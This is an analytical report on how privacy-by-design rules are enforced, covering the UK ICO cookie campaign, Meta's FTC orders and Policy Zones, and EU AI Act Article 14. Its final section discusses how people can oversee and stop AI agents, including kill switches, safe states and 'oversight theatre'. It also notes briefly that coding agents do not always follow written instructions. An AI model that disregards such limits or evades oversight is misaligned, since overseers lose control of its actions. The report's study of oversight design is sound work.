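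However, easier criteria cannot explain the improvement during the campaign. Only 415 of the 1,000 sites passed without intervention, and 564 of the other 585 passed later.

The ICO wrote to the operators of the failing sites to tell them what was wrong. If a site did not change, the ICO opened an investigation, and in 17 cases it issued a preliminary enforcement notice. Almost all the other sites changed without one. The ICO does not mention any fines in its account of the campaign, though the operators knew that formal action could follow.

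The ICO also worked with the companies that supply consent tools to nearly 80 per cent of the top 500 websites, and these companies made their banner options compliant by default. This may have achieved as much as the letters, because the choice of tool seems to matter so much. It also suggests a way around Article 25's omission of producers, since a regulator can sometimes persuade a supplier that it would find hard to fine.

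The figure of 979 comes from the ICO's assessment of its own campaign. It counts each site's most recent test, so a site that passed may since have stopped complying. The ICO is aware of that risk and plans to keep testing. The standard may also change. *Our action on cookies gives 40 million people greater control online* (2026) describes the ICO's work with the government on possible changes to the law to support low-risk advertising to people who have not consented. If the law became more lenient, more sites could pass without changing anything.

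Cookie checks can also miss other forms of tracking. *Large-scale web tracking and cookie compliance* (2025) covers more than a million websites, tested with software from the European Data Protection Supervisor. Over half used tracking pixels without consent. A pixel is a tiny image that reports a visit when the browser loads it, even if no cookie is stored. A site could therefore pass all three of the ICO's checks and still track people who had refused.

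### Whether specific rules and active checks explain the contrast

Unlike the usual enforcement of Article 25, the British campaign had a rule specific enough to test and a regulator that tested every site on its list. A specific rule may be necessary, but it clearly wasn't enough, because the rule was about as specific when researchers found widespread failures in 2023 and 2024. Britain already had official guidance and a history of fines by then.

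California's experience also suggests this. Its privacy law requires businesses to respect the Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells a website not to sell or share the visitor's personal information. The rule is concrete, and the state has enforced it, fining Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026 for ignoring the signal, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*.

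In March 2026 webXray, a private company headed by the former Google privacy engineer Tim Libert, audited how websites responded to the signal. MLex's *Google, Meta, Microsoft fail to honor opt-outs, WebXray audit finds* (2026) reports that the company tested 7,587 sites popular in California with the signal on and off. With the signal on, 55 per cent still set advertising cookies, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) gives failure rates of 86 per cent for Google, 69 per cent for Meta and 50 per cent for Microsoft. The auditors said small changes to the tracking code would fix all of these failures.

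The companies disputed the audit. Google said it was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft said that some of its cookies serve operational purposes and may remain after an opt-out. Microsoft's point is a reasonable objection to part of the method, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, and a crawler can detect a cookie but not how the company uses it. It is a weaker defence for Meta, whose code, according to the audit, never checks for the signal.

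If the audit is broadly right, a concrete rule and occasional fines did not achieve what Britain did by contacting every failing site. The comparison is loose because the rules, tests and companies all differ.

The British campaign offers a better test because it stopped at the 1,000th website. Sites just above and below that cutoff should be similar, except that the ICO checked only those above it. Researchers could run the ICO's three checks on the 200 sites on either side. If about 98 per cent of the higher-ranked sites passed and only 40 per cent or so of the lower-ranked ones did, the checks and letters would be the main explanation. If both groups passed at similar rates, changes to consent tools or publicity about the campaign would be a better explanation.

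That would still not separate the effect of a specific rule from the effect of a regulator's attention. The ICO could test this by randomly dividing 1,500 sites it has not yet contacted into three equal groups. One group would get a list of each site's exact faults, another would get a general reminder that the law requires data protection by design, and the third would get nothing. With 500 sites in each group and a pass rate of around 40 per cent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about six percentage points. If the list worked much better than the reminder, specific requirements would matter in their own right. If both worked equally well, the effect would seem to come from hearing from the regulator. The testers should also look for pixels and other tracking that the list leaves out.

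A similar campaign would be harder for most of what Article 25 covers. A regulator can load a web page without help, but it would need a hospital's cooperation or a legal order to have the hospital's backups restored. Some organisations in the EDPB's inquiry already send their staff fake erasure requests to see whether they follow the procedure. An authority could go further by opening an account under an invented name, asking the company to erase it and later looking for the name in a restored backup. This would take far more work per organisation than a crawl, so an authority could probably do it only for a small sample each year.

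## Facebook's systems under privacy orders, 2011 to 2026

A crawler can show which cookies a website sets, but not what the company does with the data afterwards. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is a rare case where outsiders can partly follow how a company handles data over many years. It has been under American privacy orders since 2012, a leak revealed how its engineers saw its systems, and it has since published long accounts of the controls it built.

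### What the two orders required

The first order settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The FTC announced the settlement in November 2011 and made it final in August 2012. According to the FTC, Facebook had to get express consent before sharing information beyond a user's privacy settings. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement* lists another fairly specific duty, to cut off outsiders' access to a user's information within 30 days after the user deleted it.

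The 2011 order did not include a fine. When a member of the public asked for one, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek civil penalties for the original offence, but that Facebook could face them if it broke the order. In July 2019 the agency announced a $5 billion penalty for alleged breaches and a stricter order, which took effect in 2020. The table draws on EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a summary by a privacy campaign group, for the first order and on the FTC's announcement for the second.

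| | Order of 2012 | Order of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | None | $5 billion |
| Privacy programme | Had to address the privacy risks of new and existing products | Also covers WhatsApp and Instagram |
| Product review | Left to the general programme | A documented review of every new or modified product, service or practice before launch |
| Outside assessment | Within 180 days, then every two years for 20 years | Every two years, by an assessor who also receives a quarterly report on the product reviews |

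The second order also prohibits Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if people supplied them for a security feature, such as a login check.

Most of the rest concerns how the company organises itself. Suppose a reviewer approves a new feature on condition that its data stay out of advertising. The company has reviewed the feature and documented the review, but the condition has little effect unless engineers can keep the data out.

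### What the assessor and the FTC found missing

Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor under the second order. In July 2021 Protiviti reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC relied on this report in May 2023, when it accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed to tighten it. The FTC alleged that the deficiencies posed "substantial risks to the public".

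The FTC heavily redacted the public version of its case, and Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three* (2023) notes that it is unclear which gaps Protiviti identified. They might be missing signatures on review forms or databases that nobody controlled, and we would need to know which to judge whether the order affected the architecture of Facebook's systems.

Two allegations are more concrete. One, described by the law firm ZwillGen, is that coding errors in Messenger Kids let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. The FTC also said that app developers had kept access to users' private data until as late as mid-2020 (Appel, 2023). A review before launch could easily miss a coding error, so the Messenger Kids case is weaker evidence about the programme than the developers' access is.

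Meta called the FTC's action baseless and said it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC had used the first in a series of reports due every two years. This objection is fair for the second order, which was little more than a year old when Protiviti reported. But by then Facebook had been required to run a comprehensive privacy programme for almost nine years.

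The FTC's proposal would have barred Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a commentary, complained that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The requirement would also have given the assessments more force. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

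### The engineers' own account in 2021

In the same year as Protiviti's report, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote an internal document about the "tsunami" of privacy laws they saw coming. The technology site Motherboard published it in April 2022. The engineers wrote that Facebook had built "systems with open borders" and that its user data had flowed everywhere, like a bottle of ink poured into a lake.

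The engineers concluded that Facebook could not confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected that commitment, known as purpose limitation. They were describing the core of the company's business. According to Computing's *Facebook has no idea what most of its user data is used for*, they proposed to send tens of thousands of uncontrolled data inputs through a choke point and label the data there.

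A spokesperson replied that the document left out the company's extensive processes and controls, so nobody could infer from it that Facebook was breaking the law. Two employees whom Facebook made available to Motherboard said some controls existed, such as a flag that travels with data when a user has opted out of its use for advertising. But they said Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

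The engineers were calling for change, which may have led them to describe the problem starkly. Still, they were writing for colleagues who could check their claims, and the two employees conceded the main point. The document also mentioned a product that would let people opt out of most advertising uses of their data. It had to be ready for Europe by January 2022, but Facebook had not launched it when Motherboard published.

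### Why purposes get lost in shared pipelines

Suppose a woman tells Facebook Dating that she is a Buddhist. Meta says it uses religious views on Dating to suggest matches but not to personalise its other products. Her answer goes to a web server, which writes it to a database and a log. The log goes into the data warehouse, where other teams compute new tables from it. Engineers use one of these tables to train a model that turns shared religion into a score. An engineer who later finds the score useful for something else sees only a column of numbers and may not realise that they are based on religion.

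The traditional safeguard is a check at each point of use, such as a line of code that blocks access to data for the wrong purpose, or a list of people who may open a table. This works for a few tables. But if each table feeds five others, a single log has 780 descendants after four steps (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). If each descendant needs its own check, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of being missing or wrong, the chance of at least one failure is about 54 per cent. Engineers also keep changing the code, so somebody has to keep re-auditing the checks.

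A company could instead keep the data for each purpose in a separate system. That is easier to inspect, but Meta's products share so much code and data that the company found separation costly and hard to maintain.

### How Policy Zones tracks and blocks data

Meta (2024) presented its answer as Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a set of tools for controlling data across its systems. The central tool, Policy Zones, uses information flow control, which restricts not only who may open a file, as ordinary access control does, but also where its contents may go next. Meta (2025) illustrates tracing with the religion data, for which the process runs roughly as follows.

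1. Engineers and automated classifiers find the fields that contain religion and attach a label to them. The label comes with rules about permitted purposes.
2. Software reads the code and samples live requests to see where the data go. If "Buddhist" enters a request and "Buddhist" appears in a log, that is strong evidence of a flow. If the code has turned a list of two religions into the number 2, the comparison finds no match, and a person may have to decide whether the data are related.
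3. At first, Policy Zones only records violations. Engineers go through them and either label the destination too, cut off the flow, or mark it as harmless because no religion data really pass through.
4. Engineers then switch on enforcement. If somebody writes new code that would copy religion data to a place outside the rules, the system blocks it.

In the data warehouse, a program reads each query before it runs to work out which tables the query would read and write (Meta, 2025). A second program compares the labels and purposes. If it allows the flow, it issues a cryptographically signed key, which the storage system checks when the data is accessed.

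The basic rule is that a new table must be at least as restricted as the tables it came from. A table that combines two sources may be used only for purposes allowed for both. For example, if one source may be used for matchmaking and safety, and the other for safety and advertising, the combined table may be used only for safety.

Once data has been mixed enough times, this rule can leave a table with no permitted use, even if the sensitive part dropped out several steps earlier. Meta therefore lets engineers stop a label from spreading in some cases, such as after an expert has reviewed the case or a mathematical technique has hidden the individuals in the data. These exceptions keep the system usable, but a mistaken exception is dangerous because later checks have no label to enforce.

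A wrong label at the start does similar damage. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which may hold a person's age or the number of seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules now settle about 85 per cent of classification requests, and a language model handles the rest. People review the hard cases and approve any rule that could weaken protection.

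### How much of the company it covers

All of this comes from Meta's own engineers, and InfoQ (2026) also relied on their account when it summarised the controls for a trade audience. In their posts, the engineers are unusually frank about difficulties. They report that integration took years, the first version used far too much computing power, and a single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

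They are less informative about coverage. Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, but Meta does not say how many datasets it ought to control, so readers cannot tell whether it covers 30 per cent of them or 95. Meta also measures how completely it can trace data but does not publish the result. The 85 per cent figure for classification describes only how the classifier reaches its answers, not how much data is covered.

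Some gaps in Meta's privacy controls are public. In 2024, systems without Policy Zones still relied on checks at each point of use. In 2025, Meta kept some data in separate silos because it could not trace how certain programs used it. It also ran two versions of Policy Zones, and a process ensured that requirements in one were "eventually mirrored" in the other. If a new label would break an existing product, engineers can suspend enforcement for that data flow and fix it later. Meta tracks these suspensions but does not say how many there are or how long they last.

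Policy Zones also does not by itself reduce how much data Meta collects. Meta presents it as an advantage that restricted and unrestricted data can now share a warehouse. Meta also writes the list of permitted purposes, so if the list included advertising, the software would allow that use. Engineers in the hard privacy tradition would object that users still have to trust Meta with all the data it collects.

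### Automating the product reviews

While building these controls, Meta began to take people out of the product reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and what to do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met the requirements. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach users.

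Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues" and auditing the automated decisions. But its documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with its Irish headquarters.

Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, warned that engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic because people can only review so much, but she also wanted humans to check the system.

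In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk division. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* relays a report of more than 100 layoffs. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, attributed the cuts to automation and company-wide technical controls.

Policy Zones can replace only those review questions that concern where data flow. If it reliably blocks religion data from reaching advertising, a reviewer no longer has to ask about that at every launch, and building such a control into the infrastructure is what privacy by design was supposed to mean. But an abusive former partner could use a new feature that shows people's locations to their contacts to find someone. Every data flow in that feature may be permitted, so somebody still has to think of the danger. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* makes a similar point when it argues that assessors need to understand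 who will use a product and whom it will affect.

Later events have not settled how well the new arrangements work. In June 2026 Meta paused a project that collected employees' workplace activity to train AI, after some of the data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible company-wide*, 2026). Because this was an internal leak of staff data, it may be weak evidence about the controls on users' data. In October two senators opened an investigation into allegations that Meta's smart glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI on them (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). A year earlier, Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) had used the same line of glasses to illustrate the company's privacy controls.

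The same month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false public statements about its data practices, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The ruling concerns what Meta told the public, so it is weak evidence about the company's current architecture, but it is a good reason not to take Meta's description of that architecture on trust. In *After a $25 Billion Deception Ruling, Why Trust Meta with an AI Agent?*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) calls for stronger federal capacity to oversee products such as Muse, Meta's AI agent.

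### Did the orders work?

The best argument that the privacy orders shaped what Facebook's engineers built is that a company seeking only symbolic compliance would hardly spend several years rebuilding its data systems. Policy Zones also addresses the weakness that the engineers described in 2021, by labelling X and blocking Y.

The orders plausibly contributed to this. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta's product reviews exist because of the FTC. These reviews produce requirements. Meta says checks at each point of use stopped working once it had to meet larger purpose requirements across dozens of systems. If that is how it happened, mandated paperwork eventually created demand for engineering, which Waldman's theory does not predict.

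But pressures other than the FTC's orders may explain these changes. In the 2021 document, the engineers worried about laws in Europe and India as well as the United States, and purpose limitation has been a general duty under the GDPR since 2018. The Irish fines added to the pressure. Meta's 2024 post does not mention the FTC.

On the opposite reading, the first order failed. It required a privacy programme that covered new products, and about four outside assessments fell due before 2021. Afterwards, Facebook still could not promise that data from one use would stay out of another. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* argued in 2023 that the second order had been ineffective too.

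For the years up to 2021, the pessimists have the better case, because their evidence comes from Facebook's own staff. The second order is harder to judge, because nearly all the favorable evidence comes from Meta and much of the unfavorable evidence is redacted. The first order's design may be partly to blame for the delay in finding the open borders in Facebook's systems. If it had required Facebook to show every two years that phone numbers given for security could not reach the advertising system, an assessor might have found the problem long before the engineers wrote about it.

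### Evidence Meta could not supply by itself

The easiest step would be for the FTC to publish Protiviti's findings and those of the later assessments with fewer redactions. The second order would seem much more effective if the 2021 gaps concerned uncontrolled data and had mostly closed by 2025, and less effective if the same gaps kept recurring or the assessors had never tested a data flow.

An assessor could also test Policy Zones directly by checking a random sample of data flows. The sample should come from the storage systems' raw records, because Meta's catalogue may omit data that nobody has labelled. If a sample of 1,000 flows contained no violations, the assessor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all flows broke a rule. At ten million flows a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 violations a day, so the sample would have to be much larger or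 concentrate on the most sensitive data.

Outsiders can test some promises without Meta's help. Academic researchers helped the news site Gizmodo show that Facebook was using phone numbers provided for security for advertising, and the company eventually stopped. Researchers could recruit 2,000 new users of Facebook Dating, ask a random half to state their religion there, and compare the advertisements the two halves see on Instagram. If about 5 per cent of people normally see a religious advertisement, a gap of more than two percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The experiment would miss any use of the data that doesn't show up on a screen, such as training an internal model.

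To find out whether the orders led Facebook to build Privacy Aware Infrastructure, investigators would need the project's budget requests and planning documents. A request that cited the FTC's product reviews would suggest that the orders did, while one that cited only European law would suggest that the GDPR did. Meta could test the automated reviews by having engineers complete the questionnaire for 200 old projects in which human reviewers had found a serious problem. An outside assessor could then count how many of those problems the new system catches.

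## What the law requires for human oversight of AI agents

The FTC's orders mostly covered how Facebook organised its privacy work and left the design of its data systems to the company. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk AI systems. The provider, which develops such a system or has it developed and then markets it, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it in use. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign people to oversee it.

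Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the technical standard meant to detail its requirements was still a draft.

### What Article 14 asks engineers to build

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks job candidates, emails rejections and books interviews. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the provider must enable the overseer of such a system to do.

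The overseer has to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. The provider of the hiring agent would need to find out where the agent fails, perhaps on foreign degrees or career breaks, and tell the recruiter. The provider would probably also need to include a screen that shows a sudden rise in rejections, which nobody would spot by reading the emails one at a time.

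The Act also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Because it requires only awareness, a provider might argue that a warning on the screen is enough, although people can know about a bias and still have it. A more serious design would make the recruiter judge some CVs before seeing the agent's ranking, or plant a few wrong scores to see whether anyone objects. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when overseers recognise automation bias or when oversight is effective, and that compliance tests will be complex.

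The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 is of little use to a recruiter who doesn't know what it measures or which parts of the CV affected it.

She must be able to decide not to use the system, and to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. She can easily correct a ranking by moving a candidate up the list. But she can't unsend a rejection, and the candidate may have taken another job before anyone notices the mistake. Engineers could make the agent wait two days before sending each rejection, though this would slow the process.

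Finally, she must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. If she presses stop when the agent has sent 140 of 300 emails, she needs a record of the people it has emailed and the interviews it has booked. If the agent is restarted, it must not email those 140 people again. The engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a safe state partway through each task.

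All five demands apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. So it could meet part of its duty by instructing recruiters in the manual to check every tenth rejection, much as a controller can meet part of its Article 25 duty by training staff.

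Article 14 is far more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate. Engineers can build this check into a system and test whether it can be bypassed.

### Logs and the deployer's duties

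Overseers can't reconstruct what an agent did unless it kept a record. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace their operation at a level suited to their intended purpose (European Commission's *Article 12*). CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging from Europe's standards bodies, groups these events by whether they help people analyse hazardous situations, indicate that the system may have changed substantially, or help the provider or deployer monitor it in use.

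*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many failures come from how people and the system share the work. For example, a log may show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether she read the CV or assumed that a colleague had. The criticism is fair, but a log that captured this would also record a good deal about the recruiter, so the provider would have to reconcile it with data minimisation.

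Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether the deployer must also carry out the oversight measures that the provider identified. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that it does not have to, or at least not clearly. On their reading, the hiring agent's provider must design and explain a way to check rejections, but the employer may leave it unused. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, lists implementing the measures among the deployer's tasks. Article 26(3) gives VDE some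 support. It leaves the deployer free to organise its resources for implementing the measures the provider has indicated, which seems to assume that the deployer will implement them. But this is an indirect way to impose a duty, and a deployer could contest it.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are not high-risk. The Act doesn't define "agent", but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, its general definitions of AI systems and models cover agents, so the same rules apply to them.

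A system can be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and the administration of justice. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sorted common agents by what they do:

- An agent that screens or ranks job applicants is high-risk.
- A customer service agent normally isn't, but becomes high-risk if it feeds into decisions on credit or insurance.
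- An agent that processes invoices isn't either, unless it assesses people's creditworthiness.
- A coding agent generally faces other rules, on transparency and the security of digital products.

Article 14 may not apply to a coding agent, even one that can delete a company's database. A system in a listed high-risk area can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format, and doesn't profile people. The provider itself assesses whether its system qualifies for this exemption.

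An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside safety check of that product. The July 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agent that only makes a lift more convenient to use would now fall outside the definition, but one whose failure could injure passengers would still be covered.

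General-purpose agents are the hardest to classify. An office assistant that can read email and open attachments can also rank job applicants, even if its provider didn't intend that use. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

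If a customer then repurposes the assistant for hiring, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must help with compliance unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the assistant for such uses. A company could therefore avoid Article 14 by rewriting its contracts and marketing without changing the product, which would be close to the symbolic compliance that Waldman describes. The guidelines make this harder but don't rule it out.

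Many cases will be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. They also ask whether an agent that trains a company's own staff belongs under education.

Some legal duties still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also manage systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among them. But Gardhouse and colleagues found little in the code about how to oversee an agent, and nothing specific about model-level emergency stops.

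### How Article 14 differs from Article 25

Article 14 resembles the GDPR's Article 25 in its open wording, but the two work differently in most other ways.

| | Article 25 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The controller, even if it bought the software | The provider that designs or markets the system |
| What it covers | All processing of personal data under the GDPR | High-risk AI systems only |
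| What the result must be | Measures that implement data protection principles effectively | A system that people can effectively oversee in use |
| What qualifies the duty | State of the art, cost, the nature of the processing, and risk | Risk, autonomy, context, technical feasibility and proportionality |
| Most concrete part | Default settings | Two people to confirm a biometric match |
| Check before use | No general approval or certification | A conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
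| Help in showing compliance | Approved certification counts as evidence | Harmonised standards give a presumption of compliance |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The most important difference between Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 25 of the GDPR is whom they bind. If a vendor sells a high-risk agent to a hundred hospitals, Article 14 binds the vendor, whose engineers can change the design for every hospital at once. Article 25 would bind only the hospitals. But if Gardhouse and colleagues are right about deployers, the AI Act has roughly the opposite weakness, because it requires rather little of the organisation that uses the system.

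Article 14 also doesn't mention cost. A provider will probably argue that the word "proportionate" lets it consider cost, but the provider has less text to rely on than a controller does.

The check before sale is a large advance on privacy law for the products that an outside body has to examine. But for most listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. Biometric systems are a partial exception, since their providers need an outside body if they don't apply harmonised standards. The provider of the hiring agent would have to produce a file showing how the stop button works before it could sell the agent. Someone would have to think about the stop button to write that file, but nobody outside the company would have to test it.

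National authorities can investigate further afterwards by demanding documents, inspecting premises without notice, obtaining a product for testing and, under certain conditions, viewing the source code. The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider or corporate group supplies both. A large AI company that sells an agent based on its own model would usually answer to that office, which reportedly had 125 staff for all its work in late 2025.

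Harmonised standards could give engineers the specification that Rubinstein and Good found missing from Article 25. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Much therefore depends on who writes the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the responsible committee draws its members largely from industry, because academics and civil society groups often lack the money to take part or don't know that they can. Gardhouse and colleagues also expect providers to keep much of their discretion. For instance, the standard on accuracy contains metrics and methods but doesn't set a minimum accuracy that a system must reach before it can be sold.

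### The new dates and the unfinished standard

Under the original Act, the duties for listed uses would have applied from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The delay in writing the standards was a main reason for the change.

Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case (Orrick). A company that starts selling its hiring agent in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 for years, as long as it doesn't substantially modify the agent. That may be difficult, because providers often replace the model underneath an agent, and it isn't settled how large a change counts as substantial.

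Human oversight has moved from Part 1 of the draft standard prEN 18229 to a separate Part 3. Part 1 was supposed to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By March 2026 the Serbian standards institute ISS (2026) had registered Part 3 for transparency and human oversight, and Part 1 now covers only logging. The current Part 3 is devoted to human oversight. The German standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)).

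The draft's table of contents is much closer to an engineer's task list than Article 14 is. It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. It also covers reaction times, overload, and testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness of that bias mentioned in the Act. DIN lists three kinds of measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. One clause is titled "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters have at least recognised the problem agents present.

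Reviewers may have had little chance to improve the text. To save time, the European standards bodies decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well, with any comments left for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If Part 3 takes this route, a provider could gain a presumption of compliance from a text whose known faults have not been corrected. The process can still produce results, as a companion standard on quality management was adopted on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*).

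In the meantime, providers can consult a practical guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor. In its FAQ, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says the AI Office is commissioning technical help to evaluate their safety.

### Can anyone oversee an agent in this way?

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 assumes that a person can understand the system's behaviour in real time and that someone can stop or reverse what it does. In their view, both assumptions often fail for agents.

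The first assumption can fail because of speed alone. If the hiring agent handles 600 applications an hour and a recruiter needs two minutes to check each one, the employer would need 20 recruiters to keep up and would have little reason to buy the agent. Agents may also call on other agents, and even the agents' developers have a limited understanding of how they reach decisions. The company selling the agent often builds it on someone else's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act requires the model's developer to disclose enough for the seller to explain how the agent behaves.

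They point out that a kill switch needs someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may have neither. The need for preset triggers applies more to automatic switches than to the stop button in Article 14, which a person can press for any reason. But that person still has to notice that something is wrong, which is the first problem again. Irreversible actions are the more serious difficulty, since even an alert overseer can't recall a payment that has gone through or a rejection that a candidate has read.

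Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, but reply that people can exercise oversight before the agent acts. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Reviewing every message would defeat the agent's purpose, but a leader who reviewed only the overall pattern might learn too late that the agent had kept declining a student's requests for supervision, each time for a sensible reason.

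They propose that the research leader first write a "normative agenda", which sets out rules and values for the agent and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. The agent works within the agenda, and she later reads the agent's records and revises the agenda. For the hiring agent, an employer might specify that it may never reject someone because of a career break, that it must refer applicants with unusual qualifications to a recruiter, and that it must get approval before sending any rejection.

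Baum and colleagues match this procedure to Article 14. Readable records help the overseer monitor the agent, an agenda stated as reasons helps her interpret what it does, and the power to revise the agenda, together with automatic tripwires, helps her override or stop the agent. The EU's data protection supervisor accepts that human oversight can happen before deployment as well as in real time (EDPS, 2025).

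Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", which makes it hard to count an agenda written beforehand as oversight. Baum and colleagues answer that each task an agent performs has its own phases of instruction, action and inspection, so writing the agenda is already part of using the system. This is plausible for an employer that revises the agenda every week, but much less so for one that writes it once and forgets about it. Baum and colleagues also present the agenda as an addition to live intervention, so people must still be able to stop the agent while it is running.

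Guidance outside the EU also combines the two approaches. Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit beforehand what an agent can do and which tools it can reach, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is also voluntary and is not specific to agents. It recommends that organisations define and document how people will oversee a system, and have a way to deactivate it if it does not behave as intended.

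Setting limits in advance works only if the agent keeps to them. Coding agents don't always follow written instructions, and even an occasional lapse would be serious if the rule were meant to prevent unlawful rejections. Engineers can enforce some rules outside the agent. For example, they can set the mail server to block any rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved, whether or not the agent follows the rule. A rule against penalising career breaks is harder to enforce this way, because it concerns how the agent weighs a CV.

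Baum and colleagues concede that current agents don't seem to meet their conditions. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which a company keeps its agenda and inspection records in order without affecting what the agent does. They conclude that companies should wait to deploy high-risk agents if effective oversight needs this kind of preparation and nobody can yet provide it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

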